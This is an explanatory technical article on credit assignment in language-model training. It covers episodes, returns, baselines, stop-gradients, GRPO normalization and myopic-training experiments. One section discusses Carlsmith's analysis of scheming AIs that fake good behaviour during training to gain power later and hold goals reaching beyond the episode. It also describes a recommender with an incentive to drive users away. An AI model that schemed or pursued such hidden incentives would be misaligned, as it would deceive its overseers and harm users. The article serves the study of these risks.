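# How episode boundaries and credit assignment determine what training rewards a model for

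## The basic ideas of episode, credit and incentive

Credit assignment, in machine learning, is the problem of deciding how much each of a system's outputs contributed to a good or bad result. It is difficult for language models because one output can have many effects. An answer from a coding assistant changes the file on the user's screen and the user's next question. It may also change the user's habits a month later, or the data that developers use to train the next version. Training reinforces only a few of these effects, because an effect counts only if it changes a score used in training and the training procedure traces that score back to the output. Researchers in AI safety care which effects are reinforced because this affects what a model could learn to aim at, such as pleasing the user now or shaping the user's requests over the coming year.

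### The training loop

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To write an answer, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a special end token or the answer reaches a length limit.

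Then something scores the output. When a model learns from existing documents, the score is a loss, which is lower the more probability the model gave to the actual next token. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, and higher is better. A reward might be a person's rating, a second model's prediction of such ratings, or a mechanical check such as whether a program passes its tests. The computer uses the score to calculate a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to each weight that would improve the score. It moves each weight a little in that direction, and the loop starts again with new text.

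For reinforcement learning, Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the core of the update as a single product:

change in weights ∝ Ψ × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of output *a* given everything before it, *s*, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that output more likely. Ψ is a number that measures how well things turned out. The output becomes more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If an effect of the output does not influence Ψ, it cannot influence how the product of Ψ and ∇ log π(a | s) changes that output's probability.

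Some companies run the training loop on live customers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor serves a version of its coding model to users and turns their responses into rewards for the next update. For an earlier autocomplete feature, Cursor computed the reward from whether the user accepted a suggestion. The method needs samples from the current model, so Cursor had to release each new version to users before it could train again. If a user accepts a suggestion on Monday and the code crashes a server on Thursday, a reward based only on acceptance does not reflect the crash.

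### Policies, steps, turns and episodes

The *policy* is the rule that gives a probability to each possible output in a given situation. For a language model, the policy is the model itself (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026). If a chat user types "The capital of France is", the policy might give "Paris" a probability of 0.97 and split the remaining 0.03 among thousands of other tokens.

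A *step* is one decision by the policy. *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, distinguishes token-level reinforcement learning, where each token is a step, from sequence-level reinforcement learning, where each whole response is a step. A coding assistant that replies with a ten-token line of code takes ten steps at the token level and one at the sequence level. At the sequence level, a chat with a single reply contains only one decision, so it is a contextual bandit problem.

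A *turn* is one complete output from the model, after which the user or environment may respond. In a chat, it is one reply. For a coding agent, it might be a command to run the test suite, and the environment then returns the test results. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) represents an agent's whole run as an alternating sequence, o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁ and so on, where o₀ is the task, each *a* is a model output and each later *o* is feedback.

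An *episode* is the stretch of interaction that training treats as one unit, normally followed by a reset of the environment. Lambert counts one prompt plus one completion as an episode in standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. For a coding agent, an episode might run from the bug report to the final patch, after which the software restores the original files for the next attempt. Episode lengths vary widely. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts easy mathematics problems at about 500 tokens and agents' episodes at 10 to 100 turns or more. In one set-up built on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Only the maximum length is fixed in advance. Yang and colleagues point out that a response ends when the model emits its end token, so the model partly determines how long its own episode lasts.

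### Returns, discounts and advantages

The *return* from a given point is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the stretch that counts. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Agents often get a single reward at the end of an episode. In *AdaStep* (2026), the reward is 0 at every step before the last, and at the last step it is 1 for success or 0 for failure. Without discounting, if a coding agent's patch works, the return from every step is 1, including the step where the agent opened its first file.

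The γ in the formula is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Say a coding agent edits a file and the tests pass ten steps later, for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, that reward adds about 0.35 to the return at the edit; with γ = 1 it adds the full 1, and with γ = 0 it adds nothing. Nearly all training of language models uses γ = 1, according to Yang and colleagues, because discounting would nearly erase rewards over long outputs. If each token is a step, even γ = 0.99 shrinks a reward of 1 a thousand tokens away to about 0.00004. Lambert adds that the reward usually applies to the response as a whole, so there is no principled reason to count its early tokens for less, though discounting may become useful again for agents whose actions are separate decisions.

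The *advantage* is an output's reward minus a baseline, and it is commonly used as Ψ in the update. Suppose a coding assistant makes four attempts at the same bug and only one passes the tests. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. With that average as the baseline, the successful attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failed attempt has −0.25. The update therefore makes the tokens in the successful attempt more likely and the tokens in the failed attempts less likely.

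*Credit* is the share of a loss or reward that an update uses to make a particular output more or less likely. It can be very crude. Methods that compute one advantage for a whole episode apply it to every token, so in a long task that fails, Zhang notes, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The *scored window* of an output is the set of later losses or rewards that the update traces back to it. Suppose a user rates each of the four replies in a chat. If the update for the second reply uses only the second rating, the window is one rating long, even if the engineers call the whole chat an episode. If the update uses the return to the end of the chat, the window also includes the third and fourth ratings.

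### Two ways to cut credit off

Developers can use a *stop-gradient* to leave part of a calculation out of an update. It passes a value forward unchanged but treats it as a constant when the computer takes derivatives. JAX, a library for numerical computing, provides it as a built-in function. For example, the derivative of x × x at x = 3 is 6. With a stop-gradient on one of the two factors, the derivative is 3, although the product is still 9. Some methods for training assistants multiply each token's update by a weight that depends on the model's probabilities. Lambert describes one such method, CISPO, which puts a stop-gradient on this weight. The weight still scales the update, but the gradient has no term for changing the weight.

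A *loss mask* marks tokens or examples that the loss leaves out. When developers fine-tune a chat assistant on sample conversations, they typically put a 0 on each token of the user's "How do I reverse a list?" and a 1 on each token of the answer. The model's answer still depends on the question, but the loss doesn't reward the model for predicting what users will ask.

### Two senses of "episode"

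The definition of an episode given above lets the engineer decide what to treat as a unit, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know how far ahead training pushes a model to look. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith faced this problem in the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), which asks whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training in order to gain power later. Such a system has goals that extend beyond the episode, so the report had to specify what an episode is.

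Carlsmith's "intuitive episode" is the natural-looking unit that engineers pick, such as a game of chess or one conversation with a user. The "incentivized episode" is the span of time after an action over which training actively penalises a model for failing to optimise. The training process determines its length, whatever unit the engineers call an episode. If training ran from 1 January to 1 July 2023, the incentivized episode could be much shorter than six months but no longer, because no update could have responded to anything that happened after training ended.

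The update has to depend causally on the results of the model's action. For example, a model acts, some gold coins arrive as a result, and the update then depends on how many arrived. If a supervisor instead predicts how many coins will arrive and rewards the model based on that prediction, Carlsmith does not count the predicted future as part of the incentivized episode. He grants, however, that using such predictions is one way to train a model for long horizons with short episodes.

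The two spans often match, since engineers tend to give the reward at the end of their unit and then reset the environment. Carlsmith uses a small game to test whether they match. Each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the engineers call each day an episode. Giving earns far more points over the whole run, so someone might expect training to favor it.

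Whether it does depends on the algorithm. With a plain policy-gradient method, the kind of update shown earlier, an agent that inherits 10 points chooses between ending the day with 10 and ending it with 11, while an agent that inherits nothing chooses between 0 and 1. Taking the point is better by 1 in both cases, and the update contains no term for the policy that led to the inheritance. So the agent learns to take, and a day is the incentivized episode as well. Carlsmith is unsure about the details, and worries that training might at first reinforce giving on good days if the agent cannot tell them from bad ones. But in a version of the game run by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, agents trained with plain policy gradients did learn to take. Agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action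 earns, sometimes learned to give, so for those agents the day was not the incentivized episode.

Treating the prediction of a single token as an episode can produce the same mismatch in an ordinary language model. The usual architecture lets computation done at one token help with later ones, and training rewards that help, so training can push the model to think beyond the next token.

It is safer to use *episode* only for the engineers' unit and to work out the scored window separately. The scored window is the part of Carlsmith's incentivized episode that one can identify from the update rule. Relying on the rule alone can miss part of that episode. The Q-learning agents' rule used only the same day's reward, yet some of the agents still learned to give.

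### Present, hidden, revealed and pursued incentives

The game also shows that a learner may never learn a behaviour that would improve its performance. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* to the extent that the behaviour would improve performance, by whatever measure is in use. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

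Their example is a system that recommends articles and is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. Its score rises if it predicts better, but also if hard-to-predict users leave, so it has an incentive to drive people away whenever some types of user are easier to predict than others. This incentive stays hidden if the algorithm is short-sighted, meaning that it ignores how its recommendations change the audience. Adding an *outer loop*, a slower process that compares several copies of the system over time and keeps the best performers, may reveal the incentive even if the scoring rule stays the same, because changes in the audience affect which copies perform best. Even then, the system may not pursue the incentive, because working out which articles repel which users may be too hard, or another way of raising the score may work better.

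That last possibility makes the categories hard to tell apart from behaviour alone. A recommender that doesn't drive users away may face a hidden incentive, or a revealed one that it isn't capable enough to exploit. Krueger and colleagues therefore ran their tests in environments so simple that any revealed incentive should affect behaviour.

Hiding incentives from a learner is a long-established and accepted practice. Any prediction task creates an incentive to fit the test questions exactly, and researchers hide it by keeping the test set away from the learner. But hiding an incentive to do something is weaker than prohibiting it. A recommender with no revealed incentive to change people's tastes may still change them by accident, and it has no incentive to preserve them either. Krueger and colleagues often prefer that it have no incentive to preserve them, since they would not want a system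 to try to stop people from being persuaded by a good argument.

All four terms describe a behaviour and its reward, not what a model wants. An incentive created by training is different from a goal the model has acquired. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. No update depends on what happens after that, but the model could still acquire the goal of collecting gold coins for all time, because a model with that goal may score just as well within the ten minutes. A model with a long-term goal may even score better. If a supervisor gives quick rewards for decisions that look good for a company's profits over the next decade, and judges them shrewdly enough, the best-scoring model may be one that aims at the company's long-term profit. Carlsmith would still count that goal as extending beyond the episode, because the later profits never affected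 a gradient.

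## How to trace which effects a training update credits

The training code determines which effects of a model's outputs could change a gradient, whatever goals the model ends up with. Anyone with the code can identify these effects by listing everything an output influences, listing every loss and reward, and checking whether the update connects each influence to each loss or reward.

Suppose a coding assistant writes a patch. The episode ends once the tests have run, and the reward is 1 for a pass, minus a small penalty for length. The user also rates the session, but the engineers only show the ratings on a dashboard.

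| What the patch influences | Score that changes | Does the update connect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tests pass | Test reward | Yes |
| How long the answer is | Length penalty | Yes |
| How the user rates the session | The rating | No, because no update uses the ratings |
| How hard the next bug in the same files is to fix | The next episode's test reward | No, because that reward goes only to outputs in the next episode |
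| Whether a server crashes on Thursday | None | No |

The next bug is the easiest case to get wrong, because its reward does enter an update. But that update applies the reward to the outputs of the next episode, which don't include the patch.

### Two routes for credit

A training update can assign credit for a score in two ways. One, the derivative route, is to differentiate the score itself, which works when the score is a differentiable function of the weights. For example, if a model in next-token training gives the actual next token a probability of 0.2, the loss is −log 0.2, or about 1.6. Backpropagation can then calculate how much a small change in any weight would change that loss.

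The derivative route fails when the software picks a token and the score depends on that pick. A small change in a weight might move the probability of "Paris" from 0.97 to 0.971, but the software can't respond by picking a word slightly closer to "London". Test suites and human raters don't supply derivatives either. The log-probability route avoids both problems. After the model has run and the reward has arrived, it multiplies the reward by the direction of weight change that makes the chosen output more likely. This needs only the value of the reward, so it works even if the reward jumps from 0 to 1 when a test passes.

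Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) call the derivative route the pathwise derivative and the log-probability route the score function in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*. The log-probability route tends to be noisier, and its noise often grows in proportion to the number of sampled quantities. The derivative route is therefore usually preferable where both work, although it also becomes noisy if tiny changes early in a process have large effects later.

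Many training runs penalise a model for drifting away from the version it started as, and this penalty can go in either the reward or the loss. Lambert describes how PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, subtracts the penalty from the reward at each token. An early token's return then includes the penalties on later tokens, so the update makes the early token less likely if it led to a lot of drift. GRPO, a method that compares several answers to the same prompt, usually puts the penalty in the loss and differentiates it directly. The derivative can't pass back through the choice of the early token, so the update ignores how that choice affected later penalties.

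### Deriving the policy gradient

The formula for the log-probability route takes a few lines to derive. Let θ stand for the model's weights and τ for the full record of one episode: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, where each *s* is a situation and each *a* is an output. If p(τ) is the probability of that record and R(τ) is its total reward, the average reward is

J = Σ p(τ) R(τ)

where the sum runs over every possible episode. Changing the weights changes how likely each record is, but not the reward that a given record earns, so

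∇J = Σ R(τ) ∇p(τ)

No computer could add this up over every possible text. But the gradient of log p is ∇p divided by p, so ∇p = p ∇log p, and

∇J = Σ p(τ) R(τ) ∇log p(τ)

This is now an average over episodes, weighted by how often each occurs. We can estimate it by running the model repeatedly and averaging R(τ) ∇log p(τ) over the runs.

That leaves ∇log p(τ). The probability of an episode is a product,

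p(τ) = d(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × …

where d gives the probability of the starting situation and P the probability of each response from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Neither d nor P contains the weights, so their gradients are zero and only the policy's terms remain:

∇J = E[ Σ R(τ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

E means the average over episodes, and the sum runs over the outputs in each episode. This is the update rule given earlier, with Ψ equal to the total reward. Since P no longer appears, computing the update doesn't require a mathematical model of the user, the compiler or the web.

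Setting d to zero assumes that the weights don't affect the starting situation, which can be false. In the game where an agent could leave 10 points to the next day's agent, the weights affected the starting situation through the previous day's choice, and the formula omits that influence.

### Why earlier rewards cancel

The formula multiplies every output's term by the total reward, including rewards that arrived before the output. On average, these earlier rewards make no difference. Take a reward r that arrived before the model reached situation s. Averaged over the outputs the model might choose in s, its contribution is

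Σ π(a | s) × r × ∇log π(a | s) = r Σ ∇π(a | s) = r ∇ Σ π(a | s) = r ∇1 = 0

The reward is the same for every output the model could produce, so it factors out of the sum. This leaves the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always 1.

A reward that arrives before a choice has no effect, on average, on how training updates that choice, as an example with a single weight θ shows. Suppose a model picks A with probability q and B with probability 1 − q, where q = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − q for A and −q for B, so at q = 0.5 it is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If a reward of 7 arrived before the choice, the half of episodes where the model picks A contribute +3.5 each, and the half where it picks B contribute −3.5. The average is 0, although each single episode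 pushes the weight strongly in one direction.

Engineers can therefore drop the earlier rewards and multiply each output's term by the return from that output onward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this reduces the variance of the gradient without changing its average. *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* (Siboni, 2026) derives the same formula without dropping any rewards. It first splits the average reward into steps and weights each step's reward by the probability of the episode up to that step. That probability doesn't include later outputs, so their log-probabilities are never multiplied by the earlier reward.

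Later rewards don't cancel in this way, because they can depend on the choice. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of a course on reinforcement learning, gives the example of someone who each morning either jogs or goes to work early, with even odds. Knowing what happened before the decision leaves the odds at 50-50, but learning that the person went to work early rules out the jog.

### The general rule

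Schulman and colleagues prove a result that covers any mixture of the two routes. They draw the calculation as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, called a stochastic computation graph. Some nodes are inputs, such as the weights. Some are deterministic, meaning that the nodes pointing to them fix their value, and the rest are random draws, such as the choice of a token. The engineer designates certain nodes as costs, which are losses, or rewards with the sign flipped. The gradient of the average total cost is then

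E[ Σ ∇log p(w) × Q(w) + Σ ∇c ]

The sum on the left, the log-probability route, runs over the random draws w whose probabilities the weights affect without another draw in between. Q(w) is the total of the costs that w influences. The sum on the right, the derivative route, runs over the costs c that the weights affect through deterministic nodes alone, since a random draw blocks the derivative.

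Suppose a user rates each of two replies in a chat. The first reply affects both ratings because the second reply depends on it, so Q for the first reply includes both. Q for the second reply includes only the second rating. The right-hand sum is empty because every path from the weights to a rating goes through a sampled reply.

The theorem gives a term only to nodes that someone has designated as costs. A server crash that is not a cost node has no term, however strongly the output influences it. Q(w) includes every designated cost that w influences, but training code often leaves some out. For example, code that multiplies the first reply's term by the first rating alone no longer follows the gradient of the total rating.

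To compute this gradient with standard software, engineers write a surrogate loss, whose derivative matches the formula. The sampled rewards appear in it as plain numbers. *DiCE* (2018) points out that this removes their dependence on the weights, which is correct for an ordinary update but causes problems for second derivatives. Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, write the same numbers with a stop-gradient around them. A reward inside a stop-gradient still affects the update, because it multiplies the gradient of the log-probability. The stop-gradient only blocks differentiation through the reward itself.

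### Four places where the connection breaks

The most common break is a reward missing from the sum, as with the user's rating on the dashboard and Thursday's crash. Nothing in the code marks the omission, so the procedure starts from a list of effects rather than from the code.

A stop-gradient breaks the connection if credit could pass through that point only by way of derivatives. Lambert's sample code for PPO trains a second network to predict returns, subtracts its predictions from the actual returns, and puts a stop-gradient on the predictions. Without it, the policy update could lower the policy loss by making the predictions worse. Designers can also use stop-gradients to withhold credit from the model itself.

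A loss mask removes an output's own term from the loss, so no reward can affect the output through that term. PPO also sets a token's gradient to zero, but only once the policy has moved the token's probability far enough in the desired direction, often by 20%. Lambert warns that this can stop a model from learning rare but important tokens, such as a key reasoning step to which it initially assigns low probability.

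The last kind of break is a reset before the effect arrives. Code that computes returns usually runs backwards through the tokens, adding up rewards, and sets the total to zero at each episode boundary. If two three-token episodes are packed into one row, with rewards 0, 0, 1 and then 0, 0, 5, each token in the first episode has a return of 1 with the reset and 6 without it.

Resetting the running total is separate from resetting the environment. If the software restores the original files after each episode, the patch no longer affects the next bug. If it clears only the running total, the changed files remain and make the next bug easier or harder to fix, but the patch gets no credit for that effect.

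### A worked example

Suppose the one-weight model is a coding assistant with two options. Option A is to write a quick patch that passes the tests, which earns +1, but crashes a server after the window has closed, an effect valued at −5. Option B is to decline, which earns 0. The model starts at q = 0.5.

Inside the window, the average reward is q × 1. The slope of the sigmoid is q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at q = 0.5, so the windowed gradient is +0.25 and the update favours A. Averaging over sampled episodes gives the same gradient, because half of them choose A and contribute 1 × 0.5, while the other half contribute 0.

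With the crash included, A earns 1 − 5 = −4 and the average reward is −4q. The gradient is −4 × 0.25 = −1.0, which favours B. With a step size of 1, the windowed update raises q from 0.50 to 0.56, and the full update lowers it to 0.27. If training continues with the window in place, q approaches 1. The measured reward is then close to its maximum, but the assistant loses almost 4 points per episode when the crash is counted.

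The crash still happens even though no update credits it. Training doesn't directly make an uncredited effect more or less likely. Crashes become more common here because they come with the quick patch, which training rewards. If A and B had been equally likely to crash the server, training would not have changed the crash rate.

### Less noise or a different objective

Engineers modify the reward in many ways before it enters the update. Some changes only reduce noise, and others alter what training rewards. They can test anything they add to or subtract from the reward by multiplying it by the gradient of the output's log-probability and taking the average. If the average is zero, the expected update stays the same. Weber and colleagues define a baseline as any quantity that passes this test, and prove that any quantity the output doesn't influence will pass.

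In the worked example, the average windowed reward at q = 0.5 is 0.5. With that as a fixed baseline, an episode with A contributes (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25 and an episode with B contributes (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. Every episode now gives the same update, so the noise is gone, and the average is the same as before. The crash fails the test because its contribution averages 0.5 × 0.5 × (−5) = −1.25. This equals the gap between the two gradients, so closing the window before the crash changes the objective.

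Strictly speaking, a baseline that includes the output's own reward also breaks the rule. In the earlier example of four attempts at a bug, the one success had an advantage of +0.75 and each failure had −0.25. If the baseline for each attempt is instead the average reward of the other three, the advantages are +1 and about −0.33. Lambert shows that the two versions always differ by a constant factor, here 4/3, so the update has the same direction.

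GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), this changes the implicit objective. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the gradient in a large group is p(1 − p) without the division, as in the worked example, and √(p(1 − p)) with it. The division doubles the gradient for a problem the model solves half the time and multiplies it by about ten for one it solves 1% or 99% of the time, so training puts relatively more weight on very hard and very easy problems.

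Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO still optimises a quantity that rises whenever the probability of a correct answer rises, so on any single problem it favours the same answers. Ge (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, interprets the division as a step size that adapts to each problem, and proves that it can speed up learning. It helped in Ge's experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but at 7 billion the difference was not statistically detectable. Lambert says that hard problems with one or two successes may be the ones most worth learning from. The division changes how much weight each problem gets, but it doesn't extend the window to include any later consequences.

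Averaging the loss over a response's length is more worrying because it penalizes each token less in longer wrong answers. Each token in a 1,000-token wrong answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token one. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists this among the distortions that can build up over a training run. Someone who looked only at the reward would miss it, because both answers get the same reward.

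Even a proper baseline depends on the text coming from the same model that the update changes. In practice, fast software generates the text and separate software trains on it, and the two compute slightly different probabilities. Suppose the generator picks A 60% of the time, while the trainer computes A's probability as q = 0.5. The average gradient of the log-probability is then 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 instead of 0. An earlier reward of 7 therefore no longer cancels, and pushes the model towards A by 0.7 on average, even though choosing A couldn't have affected that reward.

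Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, call this push "drift" and remove it by subtracting the unwanted average, here 0.1, from each output's gradient. In tests on two language models, this matched or beat the leading corrections that reweight the samples. The system in *s³* (2026), which trains cooperating agents, needed the same fix. It had used a mask to exclude tokens whose two probabilities differed too much, but the mask biased the update and the error compounded during training. A mask that seems only to reduce noise can therefore also change what a model learns.

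### A checklist for any setup

Zhang argues that "credit" means little until researchers say which unit they are crediting, what they compare it with, how far ahead they look and what they use to judge the result. Changing any of these changes the quantity that "credit" refers to, so the checklist starts with the unit.

1. Choose the output: a token, a whole reply, or one tool call in a long task.
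2. List what it influences, including later text, the user's behaviour, files left behind and the data for future training.
3. List every loss, reward and penalty that an update uses. Leave out numbers that people only look at.
4. For each effect and each score, check whether the effect changes the score at all.
5. Look for a derivative path from the score back to the weights that runs through the computation in question. A random choice or a stop-gradient closes it.
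6. Look for a product of the score and the output's log-probability. Check where the sum of rewards starts and ends, where it resets, and what discount factor applies.
7. Check whether a mask or a limit on the size of updates removes the output's own term.
8. Test each baseline to see whether its contribution averages zero. Treat division, length averaging and reweighting as possible changes to the objective, and check that the text came from the model being trained.
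9. Look outside the update for any process that selects whole models or settings by their results, since it can favour effects that no gradient credits.
10. For each effect that remains uncredited, ask which credited behaviour might bring it about anyway.

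## What next-token training credits at each position

Next-token training is the simplest case for this checklist, because the text already exists when training starts and the model's outputs can't change it. Each prediction therefore affects only the loss at its own position, though the computation behind it can also affect the losses at many later positions, which use its results.

### Teacher forcing

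Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris, which lies on the Seine". If x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on are the tokens, the loss for the text is

L = −log π(x₂ | x₁) − log π(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

If the model gives "London" a probability of 0.9 and the correct token, "Paris", only 0.05, the loss at that position is −log 0.05, or about 3. The software then feeds in "Paris" anyway, so the model predicts the rest of the sentence from the correct text. Taking each input from the data instead of from the model's own predictions is called *teacher forcing*. Because of it, the wrong guess raises the loss only at that position.

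Training thus scores each prediction by a single loss. It can't reward the model for steering the text towards something easy to predict, as it might if people read the predictions and acted on them. Nor can it penalise the model for problems that a wrong word would cause later. When a chatbot writes an answer, the software feeds the chatbot's own tokens back in, so after picking "London" it has to continue from "London", but next-token training on fixed text never tests how well the model recovers from its own mistakes.

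### Credit through hidden states

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, every position has a list of numbers called its hidden state. Attention lets the model use the hidden states of earlier positions when computing a later one. At "France", for example, the model might compute something about French geography that it uses several tokens later to predict "Seine". No random choice separates the two positions, so backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss on "Seine" back through attention to the computation at "France".

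Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separate these influences by imagining that each position has its own copy of the weights: θ₁ at position 1, θ₂ at position 2, and so on. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j. Positions only read backwards, so ℓⱼ depends on the copies up to θⱼ and on none after it. With three positions, the gradient has six parts:

| | Loss ℓ₁ | Loss ℓ₂ | Loss ℓ₃ |
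|---|---|---|---|
| Computation at position 1 | ∇ℓ₁ for θ₁ | ∇ℓ₂ for θ₁ | ∇ℓ₃ for θ₁ |
| Computation at position 2 | 0 | ∇ℓ₂ for θ₂ | ∇ℓ₃ for θ₂ |
| Computation at position 3 | 0 | 0 | ∇ℓ₃ for θ₃ |

In a real model the copies are all the same weights θ, so the update adds the parts together:

∇L = Σᵢ Σⱼ₌ᵢ,ᵢ₊₁,… ∇ℓⱼ for θᵢ

The diagonal entries represent the credit each position's computation gets for predicting the next token, and the off-diagonal entries represent the credit it gets for helping with later predictions. So each prediction is scored by one loss, but the computation at that position is credited for its effect on that loss and every later one in the sequence.

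A sequence with 1,000 losses has 1,000 diagonal entries and 499,500 off-diagonal ones, but the off-diagonal entries can be small. Wu and colleagues found that in Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, the diagonal part of the gradient was larger than the off-diagonal part throughout training.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers already knew that they could partly predict upcoming tokens from a model's hidden states, and Wu and colleagues considered two explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes things for the sake of later tokens, even though they don't help with the present one. Under *breadcrumbs*, the computation that is best for the present token also happens to help with later ones. Only pre-caching requires the off-diagonal entries.

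*Myopic training* tests for pre-caching by putting a stop-gradient on the hidden states of earlier positions. Each position still reads what came before it, but its loss can no longer change how the model computes those earlier states. The increase in loss over ordinary training is called the *myopia gap*, and a large gap means pre-caching was important.

As a made-up example of the gap, suppose position 1 uses a share s of its computation to prepare for position 2, and the losses are ℓ₁ = s² and ℓ₂ = (1 − s)². Ordinary training minimises the sum, which gives s = 0.5 and a total loss of 0.5. Myopic training minimises only ℓ₁ at position 1, which gives s = 0 and a total loss of 1, so the gap is 0.5. Preparing for position 2 also raises the ordinary model's loss at position 1. If a second model with s = 0 handled position 1 while position 2 still read the ordinary model's hidden state, the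 total loss would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Wu and colleagues call this reduction of 0.25 the *local myopia bonus*.

In the first task, it should help the model to compute things before they are needed. At each position, the model receives a random number xₙ and a flag that is usually 0. If the flag is 0, the right output is xₙ. With probability p the flag is 1, and the right output is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. A model with two layers can compute this sum easily if it computes sin(10xₙ) as soon as xₙ arrives, although that sine doesn't help with the output at that position. Otherwise it has to compute ten sines at once when the flag is 1.

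At p = 0.3, the loss divided by p was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic model had learned little about the sines. At p = 0.01, the values were 0.096 and 1.10. Ordinary training taught the model to compute each sine even though there was a 90% chance that no later position would need it (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

For natural language, they trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The losses are averages per token:

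| Model | What each position reads from earlier ones | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | The model's own hidden states, with credit flowing back | 3.28 |
| Myopic | The model's own hidden states, with no credit flowing back | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | Hidden states from the frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Bigram control | Nothing | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model typically gives the correct token about 11% less probability. Reading earlier text lowers the loss by 2.05 relative to the bigram control, and the myopic model keeps 94% of that benefit. The local myopia bonus is only 0.02, so preparing for later tokens barely worsens the ordinary model's prediction at the present one. These results favour the breadcrumbs explanation for a model of this size, although 64 tokens leave little room for preparation to help.

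Wu and colleagues then tested Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. They started from checkpoints already trained in the ordinary way because they had too little data to train the larger models from scratch. The Pythia results therefore measure how well a model performs when training stops crediting preparation, and a model that had never received this credit might do worse.

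A model can also prepare for later tokens at positions where the next token is trivial to predict, and the loss at those positions doesn't show this. In another experiment, GPT-2 learned to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros. More padding helped the ordinary model, which multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time when each number was padded to ten digits. The myopic model's accuracy on such pairs fell from 39% with padding to five digits to 5% with padding to ten.

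### A third source of credit

Real models use the same weights at every position, which complicates the choice between pre-caching and breadcrumbs. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) divide the gradient into three parts relative to a single hidden state. The *direct* part reaches that state from the next token's loss, and the *pre-cached* part reaches it from later losses. The *shared* part doesn't pass through the state, but it still affects it by training weights at other positions that are also used at this one. If a model learns to count brackets because this helps at the end of a line of code, it may also count them in the middle of the line, where the count isn't useful yet.

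One study measured the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the training signal in a small model trained to predict legal moves in Othello. The model represented even squares that didn't affect which moves were legal next. The direct part had no detectable effect on how well it represented those squares. The pre-cached part had a positive effect (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 3.05), and so did the shared part (2.93 to 9.91). Because the shared part also contributed, finding a computation with no present use is only weak evidence that training credited it for its future use.

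On a dataset of simple children's stories, however, Rofin and colleagues found a much larger myopia gap than Wu and colleagues had found in GPT-2. The loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap of 0.76. Grammatical features hardly depended on pre-caching, but a feature that tracked progress through the story did. These models were tiny, so the result doesn't fit neatly with the earlier finding that gaps grow with model size. But the two studies also differed in their data and in where they placed the stop-gradient, and a myopia gap is hard to interpret without knowing both. Rofin and colleagues placed the stop-gradient after the step that prepares a hidden state for use at other positions, so their version also withholds credit from that step.

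### Planning in newer models

Since 2024, researchers have looked for planning inside larger models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say a model is planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it to produce both that word and earlier words that lead up to it. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably produced "an" where it was needed, and it did so less often when they switched off its features for the planned word.

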